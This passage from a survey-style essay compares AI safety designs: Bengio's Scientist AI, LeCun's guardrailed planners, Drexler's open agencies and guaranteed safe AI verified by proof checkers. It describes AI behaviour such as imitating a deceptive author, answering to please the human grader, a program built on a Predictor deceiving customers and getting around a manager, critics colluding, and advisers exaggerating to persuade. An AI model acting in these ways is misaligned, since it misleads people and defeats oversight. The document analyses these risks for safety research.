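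The 2026 design deals with publication more directly. The scaffold would use a written rule to choose between the two forecasts that come true, and could publish 5%.

Sometimes any forecast would become inaccurate once published. Suppose that forecasting a 30% or higher risk of a bank failing would prompt the central bank to lend it money, cutting the risk to 5%, while a lower forecast would leave the risk at 40%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the forecast closest to the risk that would result from publishing it. That forecast would be just under 30%, which is about 10 points too low and leaves the bank in danger. A forecast of 30% would be 25 points too high but would probably save the bank. Either choice favours one outcome over another, so people have to decide which outcome they want and write it into the scaffold's rules.

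### Imitating a dangerous AI

A text predictor can also produce dangerous writing without having any goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses this problem. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the title of an AI safety paper dated 2035 and asks it to write the rest. The model's prediction depends on who would probably have written such a paper. If AIs write many papers by then, the likely author may be an AI, perhaps one trying to mislead its readers. An accurate prediction of that author's text would also be misleading.

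If the model assigns a 3% probability to such a paper coming from a dangerous AI, then about 3% of its samples should imitate one that did. A researcher who generated 100 papers would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one such imitation, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

Scientist AI avoids the simplest version of this problem because its Predictor estimates whether statements are true rather than continuing documents. The researcher could ask how likely a proposed safety method is to work, and the answer wouldn't depend on imitating anyone. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that the Predictor could still predict the next word, as a language model does. A short program could get the probability of each possible next word from it, pick one, and repeat to produce a whole paper. The risk of imitation would then return, even though every probability was the Predictor's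 honest estimate.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, argues that a useful model would be hard to train without human data, but that this data may teach it to play malicious characters. Contextualization is meant to make the model less likely to imitate such characters by default, but a user can still ask it to.

### Knowledge that stays hidden

A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting at this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrated it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The network may have enough information to work out what happened. But if people graded its answers during training by checking the camera footage, it would score just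 as well by learning to give the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. It would then answer that the diamond is safe.

In Scientist AI, "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person watching the camera would say the diamond is in the vault" are separate statements. If the door sensor, the alarm and the vault's weight all indicate a theft, a high probability for the first statement would contradict the Predictor's other answers, and training penalises such contradictions. The hope, as Bengio (2025) put it in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

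Understating a risk can be dangerous too. Under one setting of Bengio and colleagues' definition of unjustified confidence, described earlier, a low answer counts as a failure only if it is below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The Predictor could therefore put the chance of theft at 6% when the posterior was 99% without that counting as a failure, and a guardrail that blocked only risks above 10% would let the action through. Only the assumed convergence to the posterior would rule out such answers.

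Bengio and colleagues also accept that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is only partly solved. Some of a network's knowledge may be impossible to put into words, so no question would bring it out, and an inner optimiser could be hidden there. They argue that the optimiser could still do damage only by giving a harmful pattern of answers, but the safety of the design then depends again on such patterns being rare.

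### Turning a Predictor into an agent

Even if all these arguments are right, people can still give the system goals deliberately. Suppose a phone company wants customers to renew their contracts. A short program gets an ordinary language model to draft 10,000 emails and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to bring a renewal. It sends the one with the highest probability, records the customer's response, and starts again. If the Predictor gives 41% for the best truthful email and 62% for one with a made-up deadline, the program sends the second. The company now has an agent that deceives its customers, even though the Predictor's reports were all honest.

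Critics of the 2025 paper thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. One pointed out that an AI that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs as moves. Another described asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installing that code. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* notes that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

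The defender in the online discussion agreed that people could build agents this way, but argued that an oracle still lacks what makes powerful agents worrying, which is that they change their outputs to get around whatever people do to stop them. An oracle's answers depend only on what is true, so people can change the outcome by responding to those answers differently.

If a manager starts to block emails that contain false deadlines, the Predictor doesn't try to get around the manager. It predicts that those emails will no longer reach customers, so their scores fall. The program then sends whichever email scores highest, which may contain a lie that the manager is likely to miss. The program and the Predictor together can therefore get around the manager, even though the Predictor alone doesn't try to.

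Bengio wants to choose actions by asking the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, as he described in the April interview. The company could ask for the probability that a customer renews and nobody is misled. The false deadline would then score lower if the Predictor rated it likely to mislead someone. Bengio expected such an agent to have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. The July paper does not prove this, and LawZero described agents as a direction of its current research.

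### What the guarantee excludes

Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, agents built on the Predictor, hostile questions, and attempts to choose the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm from their guarantee. The guarantee measures safety by the harm expected under the posterior, not the harm that actually occurs. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, the Predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still help somebody poison a river.

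The designers must also choose a good definition of harm, H. Bengio and colleagues think that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their design can work with a weaker definition because training never uses H as a goal, but the guardrail can only block the harms that H covers.

The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If 1% of Predictors would make any particular error, and errors were independent, only one in a million would make three particular errors together. The theorem is therefore strongest against long campaigns of deception, which require many errors. It offers little protection to the engineer at the dam, who could flood the valley after a single bad forecast.

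## Planning with a separate world model

Bengio and colleagues would train a Predictor that does not plan, and leave any planning to the code around it. Other researchers would include a planner from the start but keep it separate from the world model, so that people can read its objective, replace it, and look at a plan before the system carries it out. Engineers have run simpler machines this way for decades.

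### Model-predictive control

In model-predictive control, a controller proposes sequences of actions, simulates each one with a world model, scores the results, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then measures the world again and starts over.

Suppose the dam's reservoir holds 6 units of water on Monday morning and must never hold more than 10 at the end of a day. The gate can release 0, 1 or 2 units a day, so there are 27 possible plans for three days. The controller simulates them all and picks the one that keeps the most water for longest without exceeding the limit.

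| Day | Expected inflow | Planned release | Level at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A controller that looked only one day ahead would release nothing on Monday, because the level would reach only 9. The reservoir would then rise to 11 on Tuesday, even with the gate fully open.

On Tuesday morning, the forecast for that day's inflow drops from 4 units to 2. The controller discards the rest of its plan, simulates 27 new ones, and releases nothing. Because it replans every day, a wrong forecast for Wednesday does little harm if better information arrives on Tuesday, but replanning doesn't help if the mistake is about the action the controller is about to take.

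Most planners can't simulate every possible plan, so they have to search selectively. If the dam's operators could choose among three releases every hour, a single day would have 3²⁴ possible plans, or about 282 billion. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how programs for chess and Go narrow the search. One component suggests the moves that look best, and another evaluates the resulting positions, so the program can ignore most of the possible games.

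### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to use this loop to build machines as capable as people. His main argument for the design is about capability. He thinks AI has to learn how the world works from video and other sensor data, and he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, as Brown University (2026) reported. He also argues that the design would be safer.

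LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divided the system into six modules.

| Module | What it does | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Works out the water level from the gauges |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow a sequence of actions | Predicts the level and flood risk after each series of releases |
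| Cost | Gives each state a number, where lower is better | Adds up lost water and flood damage |
| Actor | Searches for the sequence with the lowest cost and outputs its first action | Sets the gate |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Keeps a record of the storm so far |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the current task | Prepares them for a flood or for routine operation |

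The cost module has two parts. One is the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and training can't change. The other is the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future.

According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor can therefore start with a rough plan, work out which small changes to the actions would lower the cost, make them, and repeat, without having to try 282 billion plans one by one.

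In later slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the objective into a task cost and guardrail costs. For a plan that takes the world through states s₁ to s_T, the planner minimises

task(s_T) + guardrail(s₁) + guardrail(s₂) + … + guardrail(s_T)

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, because a plan can do damage on the way to its goal. If the goal is a full reservoir on Friday, a plan that floods the valley on Wednesday might still meet it, and a guardrail cost applied only to Friday's state would not penalize the flood.

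LeCun would use the same method at several levels of detail. In his example, a person in a New York office wants to go to Paris. A high-level plan includes getting to the airport, and that step becomes the goal of a lower-level plan that includes finding a taxi. Guardrails would apply at each level.

LeCun contrasts this with language models, whose developers train them on examples of good answers. He points out that some questions will always be unlike the examples, and the training may fail on those. A planner would check the guardrail costs every time it chose an action, even in situations nobody had anticipated. He also recommends replacing most reinforcement learning with model-predictive control. Developers would use reinforcement learning only when a plan didn't turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the critic. That would remove much of the training that Bengio and colleagues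 blame for unplanned goals.

### What the guardrails can enforce

According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun's examples of guardrails include "Don't run people over", a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, empathy, and subservience to humans. Programmers can at least begin to write the first two as numerical objectives, but it is much less clear how to represent empathy as a number.

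A fixed penalty for a bad outcome can be outweighed by a larger loss. At the dam, the penalty of 100 for a flood is meant to act as a safeguard. Suppose a drought makes the stored water ten times as valuable, so that releasing nothing keeps water worth 100 and releasing 1 unit keeps water worth 70. The expected values become 92 and 68, so the planner releases nothing and accepts an 8% chance of flooding the valley, even though the penalty hasn't changed. An infinite penalty wouldn't work either, because even releasing 2 units leaves a 0.5% risk, so the planner would reject every option. Designers could instead set a firm limit on the risk, but they would have to decide how much risk to allow.

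The guardrails also depend on the trained parts of the system. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network. The readable rule against running people over is only as reliable as the networks that recognise people and predict where they will walk.

LeCun's preferred world model makes this harder to check. It predicts an abstract summary of the future and leaves out details it can't predict, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. A guardrail can penalise only what the summary contains. If the model had learned to leave out the movements of walkers below the dam, no guardrail based on its predictions could protect them.

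LeCun's paper calls the intrinsic cost immutable, but lets the configurator modulate it "to drive different behavior at different times". A configurator that learned to turn down the flood cost during busy weeks could weaken the guardrail without changing its code.

Planning is also slow. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) described using finished plans to train a fast policy that acts without planning, much as people practise driving until it becomes automatic. Such a policy could imitate safe plans, but it would not check each action against the guardrails, so it would have the same weakness in unfamiliar situations as a language model.

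LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to develop these ideas. The company says it aims to build systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, October 2026) reports his view that the recent incidents with AI agents were entirely preventable. He blamed badly designed test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." But his own design would also do exactly what its cost functions specify, so its safety depends heavily on how well people write them.

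### Drexler's services and open agencies

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, doubted that people need a single machine to do all this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would develop new systems, so the collection could eventually do any job that a general-purpose agent could. No single system would need a goal for the world as a whole.

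Drexler wanted to limit each system's task, which doesn't require limiting its knowledge. A good translation program needs some knowledge of sport, law and chemistry, but it only takes in text and returns text. Developers can keep it to this task without formally defining translation, because they train and select it for translating well.

A more ambitious example is an engineering service. If the dam's owners want a new spillway, they describe it in ordinary language, and one system turns the description into a technical specification. Other systems generate designs, simulate them and score them. This is the loop of model-predictive control without the last step, carrying out the chosen plan, because the owners decide which design to build, if any.

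| Design | Cost | Yearly flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 2% |
| B | 20 million | 0.5% |
| C | 25 million | 1% |

The service can drop design C because B is cheaper and safer. The choice between A and B depends on how much the owners would pay to avoid a flood, so the service offers them both designs. The owners never have to state a complete objective, which avoids some of the difficulty of writing LeCun's cost functions. But the method takes time, and Drexler accepted that competition would push people to let AI make fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He expected people to keep control of long-term strategy, where there is time to compare options.

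In a later essay, Drexler called this kind of arrangement an "open agency". Several generative models, such as language models, propose plans in response to a prompt. Other systems criticise the proposals and help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while other systems monitor the results and suggest changes.

Drexler argued that this makes several safety problems easier. People can change the goal because it is part of a prompt. Other systems must carry out the plan, so it has to leave the system that wrote it, and people can then read it and reject it if it is badly explained. A limited budget also leaves an agent less room to gather power than an open-ended goal would.

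These benefits depend partly on the systems not colluding against people. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that collusion is fragile when many systems differ in training, information and roles, and any one of them can expose the rest. Suppose a proposed plan for the dam contains a hidden danger, and each of three critics has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same dangers, the chance stays at 20%, even without collusion.

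Copies of one model could realistically fill several roles, since developers now build many services on the same few large models, and Drexler allows one very capable model to fill any or all of the roles. That would save money, but he also said that similarity makes collusion easier. An open agency would therefore need different models, or at least different training and information for each role. More critics also mean more false alarms. If three critics each independently reject 10% of good plans by mistake, about 73% of good plans get past all three.

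A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that systems made of many parts can also defend their goals. Corporations and totalitarian governments consist of people with separate roles, yet outsiders may find them very hard to redirect. The commenter added that a whole system can drift towards an outcome nobody wants even if every part behaves well. Drexler had recognised in 2019 that researchers needed to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

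Another objection is that one service, most obviously one that designs new AI systems, may need to be so capable that it poses the whole safety problem by itself. Drexler's argument about collusion allows for highly capable services, but it works only if the critics are good enough to notice what is wrong with a brilliant proposal.

### How planners exploit mistakes in the model

The world model's predictions may be wrong even when the objective is right and everyone can read the plan. Planners tend to pick plans that look good only because of such errors, which is called model exploitation.

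Suppose the dam's world model gives a 1% chance of a flood if the gate releases no water, but the real chance is 8%. Its other predictions are correct.

| Release | Predicted flood risk | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 2% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The planner chooses to release nothing, expecting a value of 9 and getting 2. The opposite mistake, putting the risk at 15% instead of 8%, would have been harmless, because the planner would have rejected that option anyway and released 1 unit. A planner tends to choose plans that errors make look better and reject those that errors make look worse, so the chosen plan is more likely than an average plan to contain an error in its favour.

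Searching more plans makes this worse because it gives the planner more chances to find such a mistake. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster worth −20, but the model fails to predict the disaster and scores the plan above every safe one. A larger search also has a benefit, because it finds better safe plans. The results below use invented values for the best safe plan.

| Plans searched | Best safe plan | Chance of choosing a disaster | Average true value |
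|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1% | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 63% | −10.1 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A tester who checked 100 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a planner that searched 10,000 would probably choose a disaster. More search is dangerous when the model's errors are rare and large. If the errors were small and evenly spread, more search would still usually lead to better plans, though the planner would overestimate how good they were.

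Planning with gradients, as LeCun proposes, can find such errors quickly. Researchers use much the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output. A planner adjusting the releases from the dam makes small changes that improve the predicted score, and some of them may improve it only by increasing the world model's error, even though the planner isn't designed to exploit errors.

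One remedy is to penalise uncertainty by training several world models on different parts of the data and marking down plans on which they disagree. Suppose five models put the flood risk of releasing nothing at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 6%, but all agree on 2% for releasing 1 unit. On average, releasing nothing scores 7 and releasing 1 unit scores 5. The five scores for releasing nothing have a standard deviation of about 2.1. Subtracting it leaves 4.9, so the planner releases 1 unit. LeCun's slides also allow for planning by the worst case, which would give releasing nothing a score of 4 and lead to the same choice.

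None of the five models had the correct figure of 8%, but their disagreement was enough of a warning. If the records contained no storm on ground that was already soaked, however, all five might make the same mistake and confidently predict that the valley was safe, with no disagreement to signal the error. Penalties for uncertainty also make a system reject unfamiliar plans that would have worked, which is part of this design's alignment tax.

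Another remedy is to limit the search. In the example above, stopping at 100 plans gives the best average result of the four. But the designers wouldn't know this in advance, because they wouldn't know how often the model makes disastrous mistakes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed choosing at random from the better plans instead of taking the best one. A system might draw from the top 10% of plans of the kind that human operators usually make. If one in 10,000 of the operators' plans is disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of the top 10% can be, even if every disastrous plan scores well. In exchange, the system gives up the very best plans. The one-in-1,000 limit also applies to each decision separately, so a system that made thousands of decisions would still face a substantial total risk.

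Developers can also correct the model after it fails. Chu and colleagues note that an agent's own experience can make a world model more accurate in the situations that matter most to its decisions. This works well in a game, where the agent can lose a thousand times and improve, but a dam's owners can't let it fail repeatedly to collect data on floods.

### The tool AI exchange

People could avoid some of these dangers by having the system only show them its plans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then takes the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and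 some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route but leaves the driver free to ignore it. He thought even a far more intelligent planner could work this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that June that Google Maps is safe partly because a driver can easily understand a route and mostly cares about how long it takes. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read, so the program would have to select which ones to show. To do this well, it would need a model of what people care about, which is much of the problem that people hoped to avoid by not building an agent. He also argued that a powerful search through possible plans could return one that achieved the stated aim in a way the reader would never accept but might not notice.

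This can happen even if the world model is perfect. Suppose the engineer asks for a year's schedule of gate settings that saves the most water while keeping the town's flood risk under 0.1%. The best schedule by those criteria might occasionally flood houses in the next valley that the engineer forgot to mention. The engineer could reject the plan, but would have no obvious reason to, because the screen would correctly show plenty of water and a safe town. The settings that cause the flooding might cover only a few hours in November, in a schedule of 8,760 hourly settings.

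Karnofsky's tool has an advantage over an agent because the engineer can ask about the next valley before anything happens, and another system could look for harm that the first one left out. This protection is strongest for plans that people can understand and have time to question. It weakens as plans get longer and stranger, though a superhuman planner would be most useful for those plans.

A tool might also influence the plan's reader. In 2019, Drexler proposed scoring advice only by what would happen if the reader followed it. Suppose a plan is worth 5 if the engineer follows it, and the dam's usual operation is worth 2. An honest description has a 50% chance of persuading the engineer, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. Scored by expected outcome, the honest description gets 3.5 and the exaggerated one gets 4.7. Under Drexler's proposal both get 5, so the tool gains nothing by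 exaggerating.

| Description | Average result | Result if the engineer follows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.5 | 5 |
| Exaggerated | 4.7 | 5 |

An adviser that maximised the average result would exaggerate. Under Drexler's rule, the two descriptions score the same, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. The rule doesn't reward honesty either, so developers would need to train for accuracy separately. If they scored only the advice that engineers followed, an adviser could improve its record by making its advice unappealing before dangerous storms, when any plan might go badly.

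Drexler's rule also doesn't remove bad plans like the one that floods the next valley. He thought removing them had to depend on the quality of the options and of the predictions about them. He warned that competition might favour advisers that break the rule. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular system may be the one with the most appealing advice, even if that advice is harmful. He compared this to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false.

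## Proving plans safe against a formal world model

An engineer reading a schedule of 8,760 hourly gate settings could easily miss a few dangerous hours in November. A computer can check every setting against a rule if someone has written the rule and a model of the river in mathematical form. In guaranteed safe AI, a plan must pass such a check before the system may carry it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, gave this name to a family of designs that several research groups had been pursuing separately.

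The designs have three parts. The world model does the same job as before, but in a form that supports proofs. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces or checks a proof that a plan meets the specification within the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace a proof of safety, because testers may fail to find the dangerous cases. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

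### A limit on the chance of harm

In its simplest form, the guarantee for a plan is

P(the plan violates the specification | world model) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest probability of a violation that people are willing to accept. At the dam, the specification is that the valley doesn't flood, and δ is the town council's limit of 1%. As before, only the release of 2 units passes, which cuts the expected value from 5 to 2.5. If the council allowed 2%, releasing 1 unit would pass too and the loss would disappear. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help set limits like this one. A farmer who thinks 1% is too strict can at least argue with the number.

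The value of water can't outweigh a limit the way it outweighed the flood penalty in the drought described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by trying to do more.

### Weak and strong versions

Each of the three parts can range from absent to extremely ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked.

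| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Learned causal models that developers test against scientists' own models, or that experts audit in full | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no model |
| Specification (0–7) | None, the impressions of human judges, or plain English that an opaque AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties, logical rules that use neural networks to recognise things, or AI-written rules with every part audited by people | Hand-written rules for safety in general, or a complete account of what humans want |
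| Verifier (0–10) | None, or a set of tests | Automated searches for failures, including some that would cover every case if they ran forever | Searches with a known limit on what they have missed, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for a person to read |

The council's flood rule is hand-written and covers one safety property, which puts it at level 3 on the scale for specifications. The hydrologists' flood model would also be level 3 if experts had audited all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8, which can quantify what it hasn't covered after a limited running time. Where nobody can reach that level, developers can still estimate the probability of harm and block plans that look too risky, but they won't have a proof of safety.

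A single system can model some things more accurately than others. The dam's builders, for example, might have an almost exact model of the gate motor and a much rougher one of how people in the valley respond to a siren.

World models may be easier to make readable than policies. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. If the same is true elsewhere, people could understand the model of the dam and leave decisions about releasing water to a system they don't understand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can settle this in general, and that the answer may vary by field.

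### Doubt about the model

The guarantee is only as reliable as the flood probabilities that go into it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which they can't.

Suppose the dam's hydrologists have three flood models, which differ in how wet they assume the ground is. For a release of 2 units, the models put the flood risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.4%. If measurements justify weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, the average risk is 0.5%, and the release passes. If nobody can say how likely the wettest case is, the verifier has to use the worst of the three figures. The guarantee then becomes

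max over m in M of P(violation | plan, m) ≤ δ

where M is the set of models that people take seriously. The worst figure is 1.4%, so even the largest release fails.

A dam can't be switched off when no plan passes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. At the dam, it might open the gate fully and sound the sirens. The backup would also take over if a monitor detected that the river no longer behaved as the model predicted.

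Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing what people might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This avoids guessing how likely each behaviour is, but it can be very restrictive. If the list includes "everyone ignores the siren", the verifier has to reject any plan that relies on evacuation.

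They also give a simple way to account for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, the model is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the flood model has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day. The chance that it fails at least once is about 0.7% over a week and about 31% over a year. If the verifier has proved that the flood risk for a week is at most 0.5% within the model, the real risk could be as high as 1.2%, which is above the council's limit.

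Shortening the plan to four days reduces the two risks to a combined total of at most 0.9%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass the check again or move to a safe state. But the risks add up over successive approvals, as they do over the answers that Scientist AI's guardrail lets through.

The calculation is also correct only if ε holds for the plans the system picks, which model exploitation makes doubtful. In the earlier example, the world model estimated an 8% flood risk as 1%, so the plan to release nothing would pass the council's limit with a valid proof.

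### Untrusted authors and a small checker

Proofs about realistic systems are long and hard to find, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write most of them. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because its proofs can be checked, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code written by people. Users have to trust those lines, but they don't have to understand the proof or the AI that wrote it.

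A small example shows how unevenly the work can be divided. Suppose the reservoir is either low or high during a storm, and a controller sets the gate each hour. The AI claims that the controller keeps the flood risk under 1% if the storm starts with the reservoir low. As evidence, the AI gives a number for each state.

| State now | An hour later | Number | Average number an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
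| Storm over | Still over | 0 | 0 |
| Reservoir low | 95% storm over, 5% reservoir high | 0.006 | 0.0055 |
| Reservoir high | 90% reservoir low, 10% flood | 0.11 | 0.1054 |
| Flood | Still flooded | 1 | 1 |

The checker confirms that the average in the last column is never above the number beside it, so the expected number can't rise during the storm. At the end, the number is 1 if the valley has flooded and 0 if it hasn't, so its average is the probability of a flood. That probability therefore can't exceed the starting number, 0.006, or 0.6%. The true probability is about 0.52%.

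The check doesn't simulate storms or depend on how the AI chose the numbers. If the AI had made the controller look safer by writing 0.004 for the low reservoir, the check would have failed, because 0.0055 is larger. Mathematicians call such a list of numbers a supermartingale certificate. For a real reservoir with millions of possible states, a neural network could supply the numbers, although checking them would take much more computation than the two multiplications used here.

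Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about language models in *Prediction*. The models sometimes produce nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An AI trying to cause trouble could refuse to produce proofs, which would make it useless but wouldn't get a dangerous plan approved.

An AI could write the world model too, but the checker can't test whether the model matches the river. In the storm example, the AI could have claimed that a high reservoir floods 0.1% of the time when the true figure is 10%, and the checker would have accepted the smaller numbers that followed from this claim. People therefore have to inspect the model or test its predictions before they can put much trust in a proof based on it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI write models as readable programs that experts could audit. One test of a learned model is whether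 it gives enough weight to the models scientists have already built.

An accurate formal model may still be unusable because it is very hard to prove anything about. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that AI can write such models, much as it writes programs that work but are hard to maintain.

Separating the system that writes a plan from the one that checks it matters for competitiveness. Cognitive emulation and Scientist AI both require developers to build a different kind of AI, but guaranteed safe AI lets them take plans from the strongest end-to-end system available, however opaque, as long as no plan is carried out without a proof that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect much of the cost to be upfront. Once people have agreed on a specification and built the tools, they could check each new AI system fairly cheaply, whereas thorough safety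 testing has to be paid for every time.

Part of the alignment tax remains, because the system has to give up every good plan it can't prove safe. A very capable AI is most likely to have such plans in fields where nobody has a good model.

### Objections about the physical world

Proofs work best where people know all the rules. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee would be very difficult. A proof that a new drug is harmless would need facts about human cells as well as chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues agree, writing that even a perfect model of physics can't establish whether a molecule is toxic without facts about the body that only observation can supply.

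They have three replies to the general worry that the world is too complex to model.

A formal world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor, so that it doesn't overstate a plan's safety. But in a field such as ecology, the set of plausible models might be so wide that no useful plan can be proved safe.

They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are ones that could reliably carry out complicated plans against people, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then good enough world models must be possible. This is a fair reason to think such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them, since a model might be spread across the AI's weights. Proving safety is also harder than carrying out an attack, because a proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one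 plan that works and may be able to try again.

Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. Writing those beliefs down as a world model at least lets a regulator challenge them. That is a good reason to do it, though it doesn't make the model accurate.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, gave another answer in a discussion of the *Limitations* post. People can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify whatever they already have. For example, a dam could have a spillway so large that a crude flood model is enough to verify it. This works for new machines, but not for things people can't redesign, such as the human body or the weather.

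Some useful specifications avoid most of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably can't accept a login without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a certain area. But attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several, but complains that many papers on the subject substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture of methods, including ordinary testing. They and Hatfield-Dodds disagree mainly about how much of that mixture proofs can supply.

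### Writing down "harm"

Even with a perfect world model, designers would have to define what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better one.

Suppose releasing 2 units leaves the farmers with a score of 0.6 for the season, and releasing 1 unit would have left them with 0.75. Releasing 2 units harms them if the default is 0.7, the score for a normal year, but not if it is 0.5, the score for a dry year. The definition gives a clear answer once somebody has chosen the default, but choosing it means settling the political argument that the farmers and the town were already having. Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex model a challenge, "to put it mildly".

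People can specify a limit on something measurable in place of harm, such as the water level at the town's gauge. That level may track harm well in ordinary years but stop doing so once a planner works to keep it within the limit. The schedule that protected the town by flooding the next valley would meet this specification, and the verifier would correctly certify it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a powerful planner is searching for ways to satisfy it.

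One of their remedies is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than its parts. For example, requiring that a car not hit a pedestrian is easier than defining what it means to recognise one correctly. They also suggest using AI to look for cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. This could have revealed the problem with the next valley, where a rule about the town and a rule about all inhabited land would disagree. They reply to critics that almost every approach to AI safety has to specify the desired behaviour at some point. Bengio and colleagues faced the same difficulty because their guardrail needed a definition of the harmful event H.

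### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In mid-2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme to pursue the idea. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, designed and directed it. One part would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

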